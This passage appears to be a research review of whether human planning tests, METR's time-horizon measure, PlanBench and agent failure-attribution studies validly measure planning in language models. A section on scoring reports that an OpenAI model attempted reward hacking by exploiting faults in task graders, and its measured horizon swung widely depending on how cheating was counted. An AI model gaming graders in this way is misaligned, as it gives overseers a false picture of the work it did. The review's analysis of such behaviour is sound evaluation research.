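Human memory tests are hard because people can no longer see the material, whereas a model usually still has it in the conversation. In Hou and colleagues' version of a word-learning test, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words in the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, and didn't improve in later rounds. Because the models still had access to the list, these scores don't measure learning or memory in the usual sense.

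Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used three tests, including a version of the search for hidden tokens that Owen gave his frontal-lobe patients. The score was the share of tokens found, minus a penalty for avoidable errors such as reopening a box already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier choices. The ten models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures.

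Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the search, while models struggle to work with information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, so it may have misread the pictures. On the text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range.

The tower puzzles have a similar problem. A person moving real disks mainly has to remember the plan, whereas a model writing out its moves mainly has to keep track of where the disks are.

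### Instructions hidden in the format

A small change in wording can give a model information that the test is supposed to make it discover. Hao and colleagues' card-sorting prompt included a sentence saying that the rule would never combine two features. Without that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed. The first set of scores alone would have suggested that the three models were about equally flexible.

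The answer format also matters. On a text version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5 scored 54 per cent when it chose from eight options and 61 per cent when it had to write the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56 and 39 per cent on the same items, so which model scored higher depended on the format.

Some answers may not reflect the ability being tested. Hou and colleagues measured models' confidence by asking them to bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time. Most of the constant betting seems to have come from a preference for a label.

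### Familiar puzzles with something changed

Tests of executive function are meant to be new to the person taking them, but the Tower of Hanoi and its solution are all over the internet. In a two-disk attempt published by Shojaee and colleagues, the model recalled the formula for the minimum number of moves. It also found the description of the goal unclear and assumed the "standard Tower of Hanoi goal". That assumption happened to be right, but it would fail on the irregular arrangements that psychologists use.

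Researchers can test whether a model is recalling a solution by slightly changing a famous puzzle. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models solved 25 well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions. The models often gave the remembered solution even though it no longer fitted. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), showing models examples of altered problems helped, but a gap of more than 30 per cent remained between their performance on the altered problems and on the originals.

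*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested nine models on real riddles and on altered versions that look similar but need a literal answer. To check for memorisation, it gave each model the first 40 per cent of each riddle, and some models completed up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to answer a riddle correctly if they had memorised it, but less likely to answer its altered version correctly. A general difference in ability would have moved both results in the same direction.

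A model that fails an altered puzzle may still be able to solve it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes tests on famous puzzles that a small edit had made trivial. Reasoning models still gave the original solution about a fifth of the time, but all the models did better when the researchers also changed the wording so that the puzzle no longer resembled the original. Part of the difficulty was resisting a familiar answer, much as in the Stroop test, so altered puzzles also measure more than one ability.

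Hao and colleagues changed only the names in the card-sorting test, so that models classified alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The test's logic stayed the same. The models did about as well as before, so they didn't depend on the test's usual wording. They could still have recognised the structure and used a strategy learned from other examples.

For the Tower of Hanoi, new names would make it harder to recite a stored list of moves, and irregular start and goal positions would make the standard list useless. A model could still use goal recursion, but so could a person who has learned it.

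### Planning without writing anything down

In Owen's 1995 experiment, people worked out the solution in their heads and gave only the number of moves. An obvious equivalent for a model is to have it answer without writing out its reasoning. The model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass, and anything it works out within that pass stays unwritten.

There is evidence that language models do some planning of this kind. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is a/an", where the right article depends on the next word, "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. The researchers count a success as planning only if the model already represents the later word internally and that representation causes the model to produce it. This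 standard is stricter than requiring a correct answer, but the model has to look only one word ahead.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) cites earlier work in which even small models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass, almost without error, after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. Models that trained only on problems of one depth, and got credit only if every step was right, discovered much shallower strategies. The networks can evidently carry out a long unwritten plan, but they have trouble learning how without easier problems to train on.

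In ordinary written reasoning, models seem to anticipate only a little of what they will write next. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports an attempt to predict a model's next eight tokens from its internal state. For the next two tokens, the correct one was among the top five predictions more than half the time. Predictions further ahead worked only on tasks with a regular pattern, which a whole-tower Hanoi puzzle also has.

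A model's immediate answer is still not equivalent to human planning in the head. Owen's patients took longer over harder problems, whereas a model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. Written reasoning allows more computation, but it also gives the model notes to reread, which people planning in their heads don't have. De Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out of their 2025 study because the human tests demand quick responses. That makes sense for the flanker task, which people complete in under half a second, but not for tower puzzles, where people can take time to plan.

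### Do models' scores group together as people's do?

In people, scores on executive tests are related but form partly separate groups, as in Miyake's study of 137 students. If models' scores formed the same groups, that might suggest the tests measure similar abilities in people and models.

Hou and colleagues divided their 13 tasks into five groups used in human psychology, such as working memory and cognitive control. They then tried to predict how models from one family, such as Llama, would score on a task, using a rule based only on data from other families. Knowing the models' scores on other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3 per cent, which could easily be chance, since about 15 per cent of all possible random groupings did at least as well.

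A comparison with 345 people on five of the tasks was less clear. In people, tasks in the same group correlated more strongly than tasks in different groups, by 0.16 on average. In models, the difference was −0.02. But the gap between these figures could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.37, so the study doesn't establish that models lack the human pattern.

Models that do well on one test strongly tend to do well on others. In Hou and colleagues' data, a single dimension explained 39 per cent of the variation and correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75 per cent of the variation. Such a factor isn't necessarily like general intelligence in people. In a group of children aged 4 to 15, nearly all test scores would correlate because older children do better at most things.

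The models are also not independent subjects. The 54 models came from 23 families, and if the models within each family were identical, there would effectively be only 23 test-takers. Hou and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families when they calculated uncertainty, but the families are related too. For example, one reasoning model that de Langis and colleagues tested is a version of Meta's Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Many developers also train on much of the same internet text. Two scores may therefore rise together because developers taught both skills at once, even if a model uses separate processes for them. And when every model gets a perfect score on a test, as on repeating 50 digits, that score can't correlate with any other.

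Tests designed for models have the same problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,040 questions about planning problems and found two dimensions. The first was judging whether an action is possible and what it leads to. The second was working out which positions are reachable and what must happen on every route to the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first would include knowing where the small disk may go, and the second would include knowing that the largest disk must be uncovered at some point.

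The statistical model that fitted best multiplies the chances of success on the two dimensions. A language model with a 90 per cent chance on one and a 20 per cent chance on the other would answer correctly 18 per cent of the time, so strength on one can't make up for weakness on the other. Larger model size and written reasoning improved performance on the first dimension but hardly changed it on the second.

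This result came from just 11 models in three families, and the analysis treated the same model under different prompts as separate test-takers. But the researchers also tested the second dimension by experiment. Giving one model a complete list of reachable positions raised its accuracy on reachability questions from 57 to 70 per cent, while a misleading list lowered it. I find the experiment more convincing than the correlations because it changed only the information in the prompt.

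### Tests without patients

The tower puzzles became tests of planning largely because patients with known brain damage failed them. There is no comparable group of models, so Hao and colleagues tried to create one by asking models to role-play patients. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to simulate poor inhibition, it completed 1.5 rules instead of 5. But as the researchers acknowledge, it may only have imitated descriptions of such patients in its training data, so the result can't show which process the test depends on.

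Removing part of a working system is closer to studying an injury. Loconte and colleagues describe a system built from six language-model modules that solved tower puzzles better than a single model. The system proposed more illegal moves when its designers removed the module that checked moves against the rules. This confirms that the module worked, but its function was already known because the designers had assigned it. An ordinary language model has no such labelled part, so researchers would first have to find one before running a similar experiment.

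Without patients to study, it is also unclear what a low score predicts for a language model. When a person scores in the bottom 1 per cent, a clinician can infer that they may have trouble elsewhere, because the clinician knows how people with such scores tend to live and work. The same score from GPT-3.5 doesn't support that inference. The underlying question is whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call construct equivalence in *Large language model psychometrics*.

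### Inferences that survive

The tests are still useful for comparing conditions within one model. For example, GPT-5's improvement on the token search shows that its low score with pictures alone didn't come from an inability to search systematically. This holds whether or not the test measures the same ability in people. Success on an unfamiliar problem also shows that the model can do at least that task, by whatever means.

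Comparing models' errors with people's can also be informative. Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with much the same parts of the tests as people did, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models showed either no such correlation or a negative one. But similar difficulties don't prove a similar process. AICON's success at predicting patients' failures on the Tower of London also illustrates this.

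A good tower test for a model would compare problems that differ only in whether they need a conflict move. It would use new names and irregular arrangements, and a program would block illegal moves and show the position after each legal one. If the model failed only the problems with conflict moves, it probably had not misunderstood the rules or lost track of the disks. The test still would not show whether the model had failed to look ahead or failed to resist the tempting move, which was also unclear for Goel and Grafman's patients.

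## Do tests of long tasks show whether an AI agent can plan?

Developers usually test AI agents on long tasks, mostly in software, rather than on tower puzzles, and count how many the agents finish. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit research group. A long horizon looks like evidence of planning because long tasks usually have many steps that depend on one another. Tower scores looked like evidence for similar reasons.

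### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system succeeds at 50 per cent of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

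METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled people to do the task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. A fourth engineer who gives up after eight hours does not change the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that each task typically has about four attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

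The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50 per cent horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

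If a hypothetical agent has *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, and *t* is in minutes, then log₂ *t* is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 14% |

The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of only 26 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of 38 seconds. METR publishes the 80 per cent horizon but not the 99 per cent one, because measuring the 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

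An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply even odds on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

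### The figures for 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She published a follow-up, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), seven weeks later, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

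The interval is so wide because the newest models solve nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks in January, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Stronger models have come out since, and the tasks are probably too easy to give a useful figure for them.

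METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

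### Does a longer task need more planning?

The minimum number of moves is a poor guide to the difficulty of a tower problem. The time a person needs for a software task is a better guide to how hard the task is for an AI system, but the relationship is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 systems and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

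Even if the time a task takes people were a perfect measure of its difficulty, it would not show how much planning the task requires. A task may take an engineer two hours because it involves reading unfamiliar code or looking things up. METR says agents are faster partly because they have less to look up, so people spend some of that time on work that a model doesn't have to do.

METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. By this standard, a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi is hardly a long task either. The binary rule gives each move from its position in the sequence alone, so many people could write out different parts of the solution at the same time.

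However, steps can depend on one another without anyone having planned them. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems, so nobody could plan all the repairs in advance. An agent might make a lot of progress by fixing whatever problem the latest error message identifies, much as AICON chose each Tower of London move from the current position. An agent could therefore reach the same horizon by planning well or by recovering well from mistakes.

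### What else changes the score?

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the program that marks it. METR looks for such cheating, called reward hacking, with automatic searches and human reviewers. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how cheating was treated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and R&D World give the figures:

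| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are already scarce. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. None of these ways of counting is right for a question about planning, because a cheating attempt shows that the agent didn't do the work as intended, but not whether it could have. Finding the loophole may also have taken some planning.

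The score also reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks. In January it changed both the tasks and its evaluation software, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is somewhat reassuring, but those intervals were so wide that an estimate could change considerably and still fall within them.

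Repeated attempts at the same task usually give the same result. If the attempts were independent and the basic curve were correct, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts should be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent were. An agent's result on a task is therefore quite repeatable, so six attempts at one task are much less informative than one attempt at each of six tasks.

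The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, provided the human times are not biased more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

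### A benchmark that asks for a plan

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, tests planning much more directly. Many of its problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks, as in one of Apple's puzzles. The model gets a list of permitted actions, a starting position and a goal, and replies with a complete plan. A program checks whether every action is legal and whether the plan reaches the goal.

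The benchmark also includes disguised problems, in which unrelated words replace the names of actions and relations. For instance, picking up a block might be called "attack". The logic is unchanged, so both versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program.

In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones. It solved about 24 per cent of larger ordinary problems, which needed plans of at least 20 steps. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and two colleagues gave newer models harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard versions as LAMA, a well-known planning program. The models still did worse on disguised problems, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these results are a minimum for current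 models.

Exact checking removes most of the doubt about scoring, and the disguised problems help to separate planning from familiarity. If o1-preview had planned only from the rules, new names should have made no difference, so the 45-point gap must come from something else, such as memory of similar problems or confusion caused by a word like "attack". But o1-preview still solved half the disguised problems, so it can't have relied entirely on familiar names.

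Length is a problem in PlanBench too, because a larger puzzle gives the model more chances to make a mistake while carrying out a sound plan. PlanBench also supplies the goal and every permitted action, so a good score doesn't show whether a model could handle the kind of loosely defined problem that the architect studied by Goel and Grafman couldn't solve.

### Work without an answer key

Some newer tests use work that a program can't mark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

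Work like this includes more of ordinary planning, such as deciding what a good result would look like. It is also a very impure test of planning, because a report may fall short if the model planned it badly, misjudged what readers needed, wrote poorly, or didn't know how the organisation normally works. A pass mark also doesn't show how close each model came to passing.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement too. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument requires hardly any planning, so this result suggests that weak judgement could partly explain the poor results on the test-design task.

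Results from inside AI companies give the most direct evidence on whether a long horizon predicts useful work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the slope of the invented example would complete about 81 per cent of three-hour tasks, so METR's figures seem to be a poor guide to performance on this work. Because success varies so much between kinds of work, no single task length describes what the agents can do.

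Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a much larger gap at the 80 per cent level. Extrapolating from METR's results, he puts the horizon of the best models at the start of September at 26.7 hours. His central estimate for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, a ratio of 133. For Google the ratio is 177.

The size of these ratios is uncertain. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not from a METR measurement, and the workplace figures use different tasks and a different standard of success. The 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of the invented agent's tasks at every length were impossible because it lacked access to a file or a colleague, its 80 per cent horizon would fall from 26 minutes to five, while its 50 per cent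 horizon would fall only from 128 minutes to 85.

This alone can't explain a ratio of 133, and METR expects a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and unstated requirements. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It also likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, who would need longer than someone familiar with the project.

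### How to check what a benchmark measures

AI researchers have begun to borrow methods for this from psychology. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were trying to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that they measured it | 53% |
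| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 48 per cent were contested. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
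- Measure nothing else, as far as possible.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
- Explain the limits of any data reused from older tests.
- Prepare for models that saw the answers in training.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers. To follow the second recommendation, a tester can check separately whether a model can use the required answer format. With a tower puzzle, the tester could give the model a correct solution in words and ask for it as a list of numbered moves. A model that can't do this would fail the puzzle even with a perfect plan.

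METR does fairly well by these standards. It defines what it measures, times people on the same tasks and reports uncertainty. But it measures task completion, and any conclusion about planning is an interpretation that readers add.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* offers a statistical method. As in Hou and colleagues' data, an ordinary search for common factors tends to find one big factor that mostly reflects model size. An invented example with four models shows how this can hide a narrower ability:

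| Model | Tower puzzle | Route planning | History questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| Small B | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Large C | 60 | 63 | 71 |
| Large D | 70 | 72 | 70 |

All three scores rise together, but when models of the same size are compared, B and D score about ten points higher than A and C on both planning tests and one point lower on history. So the two planning tests share something that neither model size nor general knowledge explains.

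The thesis estimates all of this at once, in what it calls a structured capabilities model. Size influences each ability, the abilities influence the scores, and each score also contains measurement error:

ability = (effect × log of size) + whatever is particular to the model

score = (weight × ability) + error

On a large collection of published results for open models, this method fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model, after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method that extracts abilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. The method can show that some tests belong together, but someone still has to argue that the shared ability is planning. In the invented example, the shared ability might equally be keeping track of positions.

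Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this argument needs a theory. A nomological network, an idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, sets out how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tests. Researchers write it down first and then check whether the scores behave accordingly. Freiesleben takes reasoning as his example, and starts from a theory of human abilities in which planning is one of the tasks that make up reasoning. A small network for planning might predict that:

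- scores on planning tests with different materials go together, even among models of the same size;
- scores fall when a problem needs more look-ahead, but much less when it only has more easy steps;
- scores improve when someone supplies the plan, and improve less when someone supplies only the current position.

A test that fitted all of these predictions would be more likely to measure planning than one that only looked like a planning problem. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong, and the network doesn't show which.

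The philosopher and psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, since researchers have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours to parts of a model. Borsboom also objects that few psychological terms can be defined by a network of relations. Freiesleben replies that these networks are sparse in psychology because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a model can take any number.

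That reply is only partly convincing, because more tests don't supply more independent models. Starting from a human theory is also risky, since the groupings used in human psychology hardly helped Hou and colleagues predict models' scores. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may turn out to be different, but prefers to start from the human one because people will read "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

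### When a forecast is enough

Someone deciding whether to use an agent may not care whether it plans. If an agent completes 90 per cent of a company's routine software repairs, the company can expect it to complete about 90 per cent of similar repairs next month, whether or not it plans them. Freiesleben discusses a third view of validity, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which the evidence has to support a particular interpretation and use of a score. On this view, a forecast like the company's needs evidence that the score predicts success, but not a theory of planning.

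The same defense applies to METR's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts success on METR's software tasks well overall. Their own model gives each system a single ability score, and they found that these scores, once rescaled, almost match METR's estimates. The horizon therefore works much like a general score for software ability, expressed in hours. Such a score can be useful for comparing models and tracking progress even if it doesn't isolate any one skill.

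How well a test forecasts success depends on how closely it resembles the new situation. On tasks that involved understanding videos, METR found little relation between how long humans took and whether AI succeeded. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the tasks, tools or supervision change, the old success rate may no longer apply, so it helps to know what produced it.

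Suppose two agents both have a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks. One works out where its actions will lead before it takes them, while the other tries something, reads the error message and repairs the damage. If companies then have both agents work on live customer records, where deletions are permanent, the first may do about as well as before, but the second can no longer rely on repairs. Nobody could predict this difference from the agents' identical scores, but they could from a test that measured look-ahead separately from recovery.

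Safety arguments can also depend on why an agent fails long tasks. A developer might argue that an agent is unlikely to carry out a long harmful scheme because it fails most tasks of that length. Better tools may not help much if the agent can't plan, but if it plans well and fails because it loses track of files or runs out of tokens, a new scaffold could fix the problem without any change to the model.

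## How can an evaluator find out why an agent failed a long task?

An AI agent leaves a log of its actions, the results it saw and often its written reasoning, so an evaluator has more evidence than an examiner who watches a patient move beads. Most researchers read the logs of failed runs and name what went wrong. Fewer change something in a run to see whether the agent then succeeds.

### Putting names to failures

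In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the researchers lengthened them by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. They sorted the failures into seven categories, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgetting an instruction. Planning and memory failures became dominant as the tasks grew longer.

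A language model assigned these labels, and people checked only 40 runs. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call half the runs planning failures, they will agree on half the runs by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.61 on the 40 runs. The model and one human reached 0.84, so the model's labels were close to that person's. Both could still have been wrong in the same way.

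The categories also overlap, as Wang and colleagues intended. In one of their examples, a shopping agent filters for new products but much later puts a refurbished one in the basket. An evaluator could call this a planning error or a memory failure. The choice matters because a developer might respond to a planning error with more training and to a memory failure with a reminder.

Planning seems especially hard to label. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person found planning in 11 of 56 steps and a model found it in 22, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.22. That comparison was tiny and covered agents' behavior in general, not just their failures. Clear definitions and practice improve agreement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the first round of labelling, but two people later reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the type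 of label. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two panels checked 182 failed runs for 18 kinds of failure and reached an agreement of 0.66. A language model reached 0.51 against the panels' combined labels.

### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer. At step 5 it takes the refund rate from an outdated policy. At step 20 it pays the wrong amount and can't reverse the payment. At step 30 the accounting program rejects its report because the totals don't match. That error message is the first visible sign of trouble, but the agent made its first mistake 25 steps earlier.

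Researchers also differ on which step to look for. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repairs, which is step 5 here. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point after which no continuation can succeed. That is step 20, because the agent could have found the current policy at any time before it paid.

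In the 1,140 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. It later corrected a different mistake in the budget but kept the wrong room price in the final plan.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how mistakes spread. The study covered 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. Two people independently marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one occurred. Language models classified 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs as either new faults or consequences of earlier ones.

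Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45 per cent of all errors, and planning errors made up 24 per cent. But only 35 per cent of the faulty actions were new errors, compared with 69 per cent of the reasoning errors. In runs that went wrong, the first error was most often one of reasoning or planning (46 per cent together), so someone who only counted errors would wrongly conclude that agents mainly have trouble issuing commands. These figures are approximate, because two language models agreed only moderately (0.64) on whether an error was new.

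The 46 per cent combines reasoning and planning errors, and planning may be the smaller share. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) separates them for a set of customer-service tasks, where 61 per cent of critical errors arose in reasoning and 15 per cent in planning. On software tasks, a larger share arose while agents were editing and checking code. The split also depends partly on how the categories are defined. Predicting an action's result is part of planning, but a taxonomy may classify a wrong prediction as a reasoning error.

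Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 per cent of the failed runs. Among runs that contained a mistake, agents still solved the task in 72 per cent of software runs but only 19 per cent of computer-use runs. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test reveals a mistake that the agent has overlooked. If they are right, the same planning mistake may ruin one task but do no harm in another that gives better feedback.

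### Finding the decisive step automatically

Reading logs this long is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best found the exact step in 13 per cent of runs. Their method reached 24 per cent by retrieving suspicious passages and checking whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best results were 27 per cent on software tasks and 32 per cent on computer use. A small model they trained on labelled runs did better than the large ones, so the difficulty seems to come partly from a lack of suitable training.

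People often disagree about the step too. When two of Zhang's annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40 per cent of the time, and in 38 per cent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. These runs averaged 156 steps, far longer than most in Rahman's study, where agreement was better. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 logs of several agents working together. The experts differed on the step in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task.

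In and colleagues argue that models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *DoVer*. They reviewed 29 cases from an existing benchmark and judged the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 named the official step in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. Uncertain labels can't explain all the low scores, though, because models also did poorly on Rahman's runs.

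An evaluator can be certain of a failure's cause by causing it deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replayed the successful beginning of a run, inserted one error and let the run continue, producing 12,326 failures with known causes. But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, a simple program that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The program did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors and worse on natural failures, so their ranking depended on the proportion of each.

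### Changing the run instead of reading it

Even when everyone accepts a label for a failure, the problem it describes may not have caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types drawn from 150 runs. Its creators noted that failures to verify the work were also frequent in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run explains little by itself.

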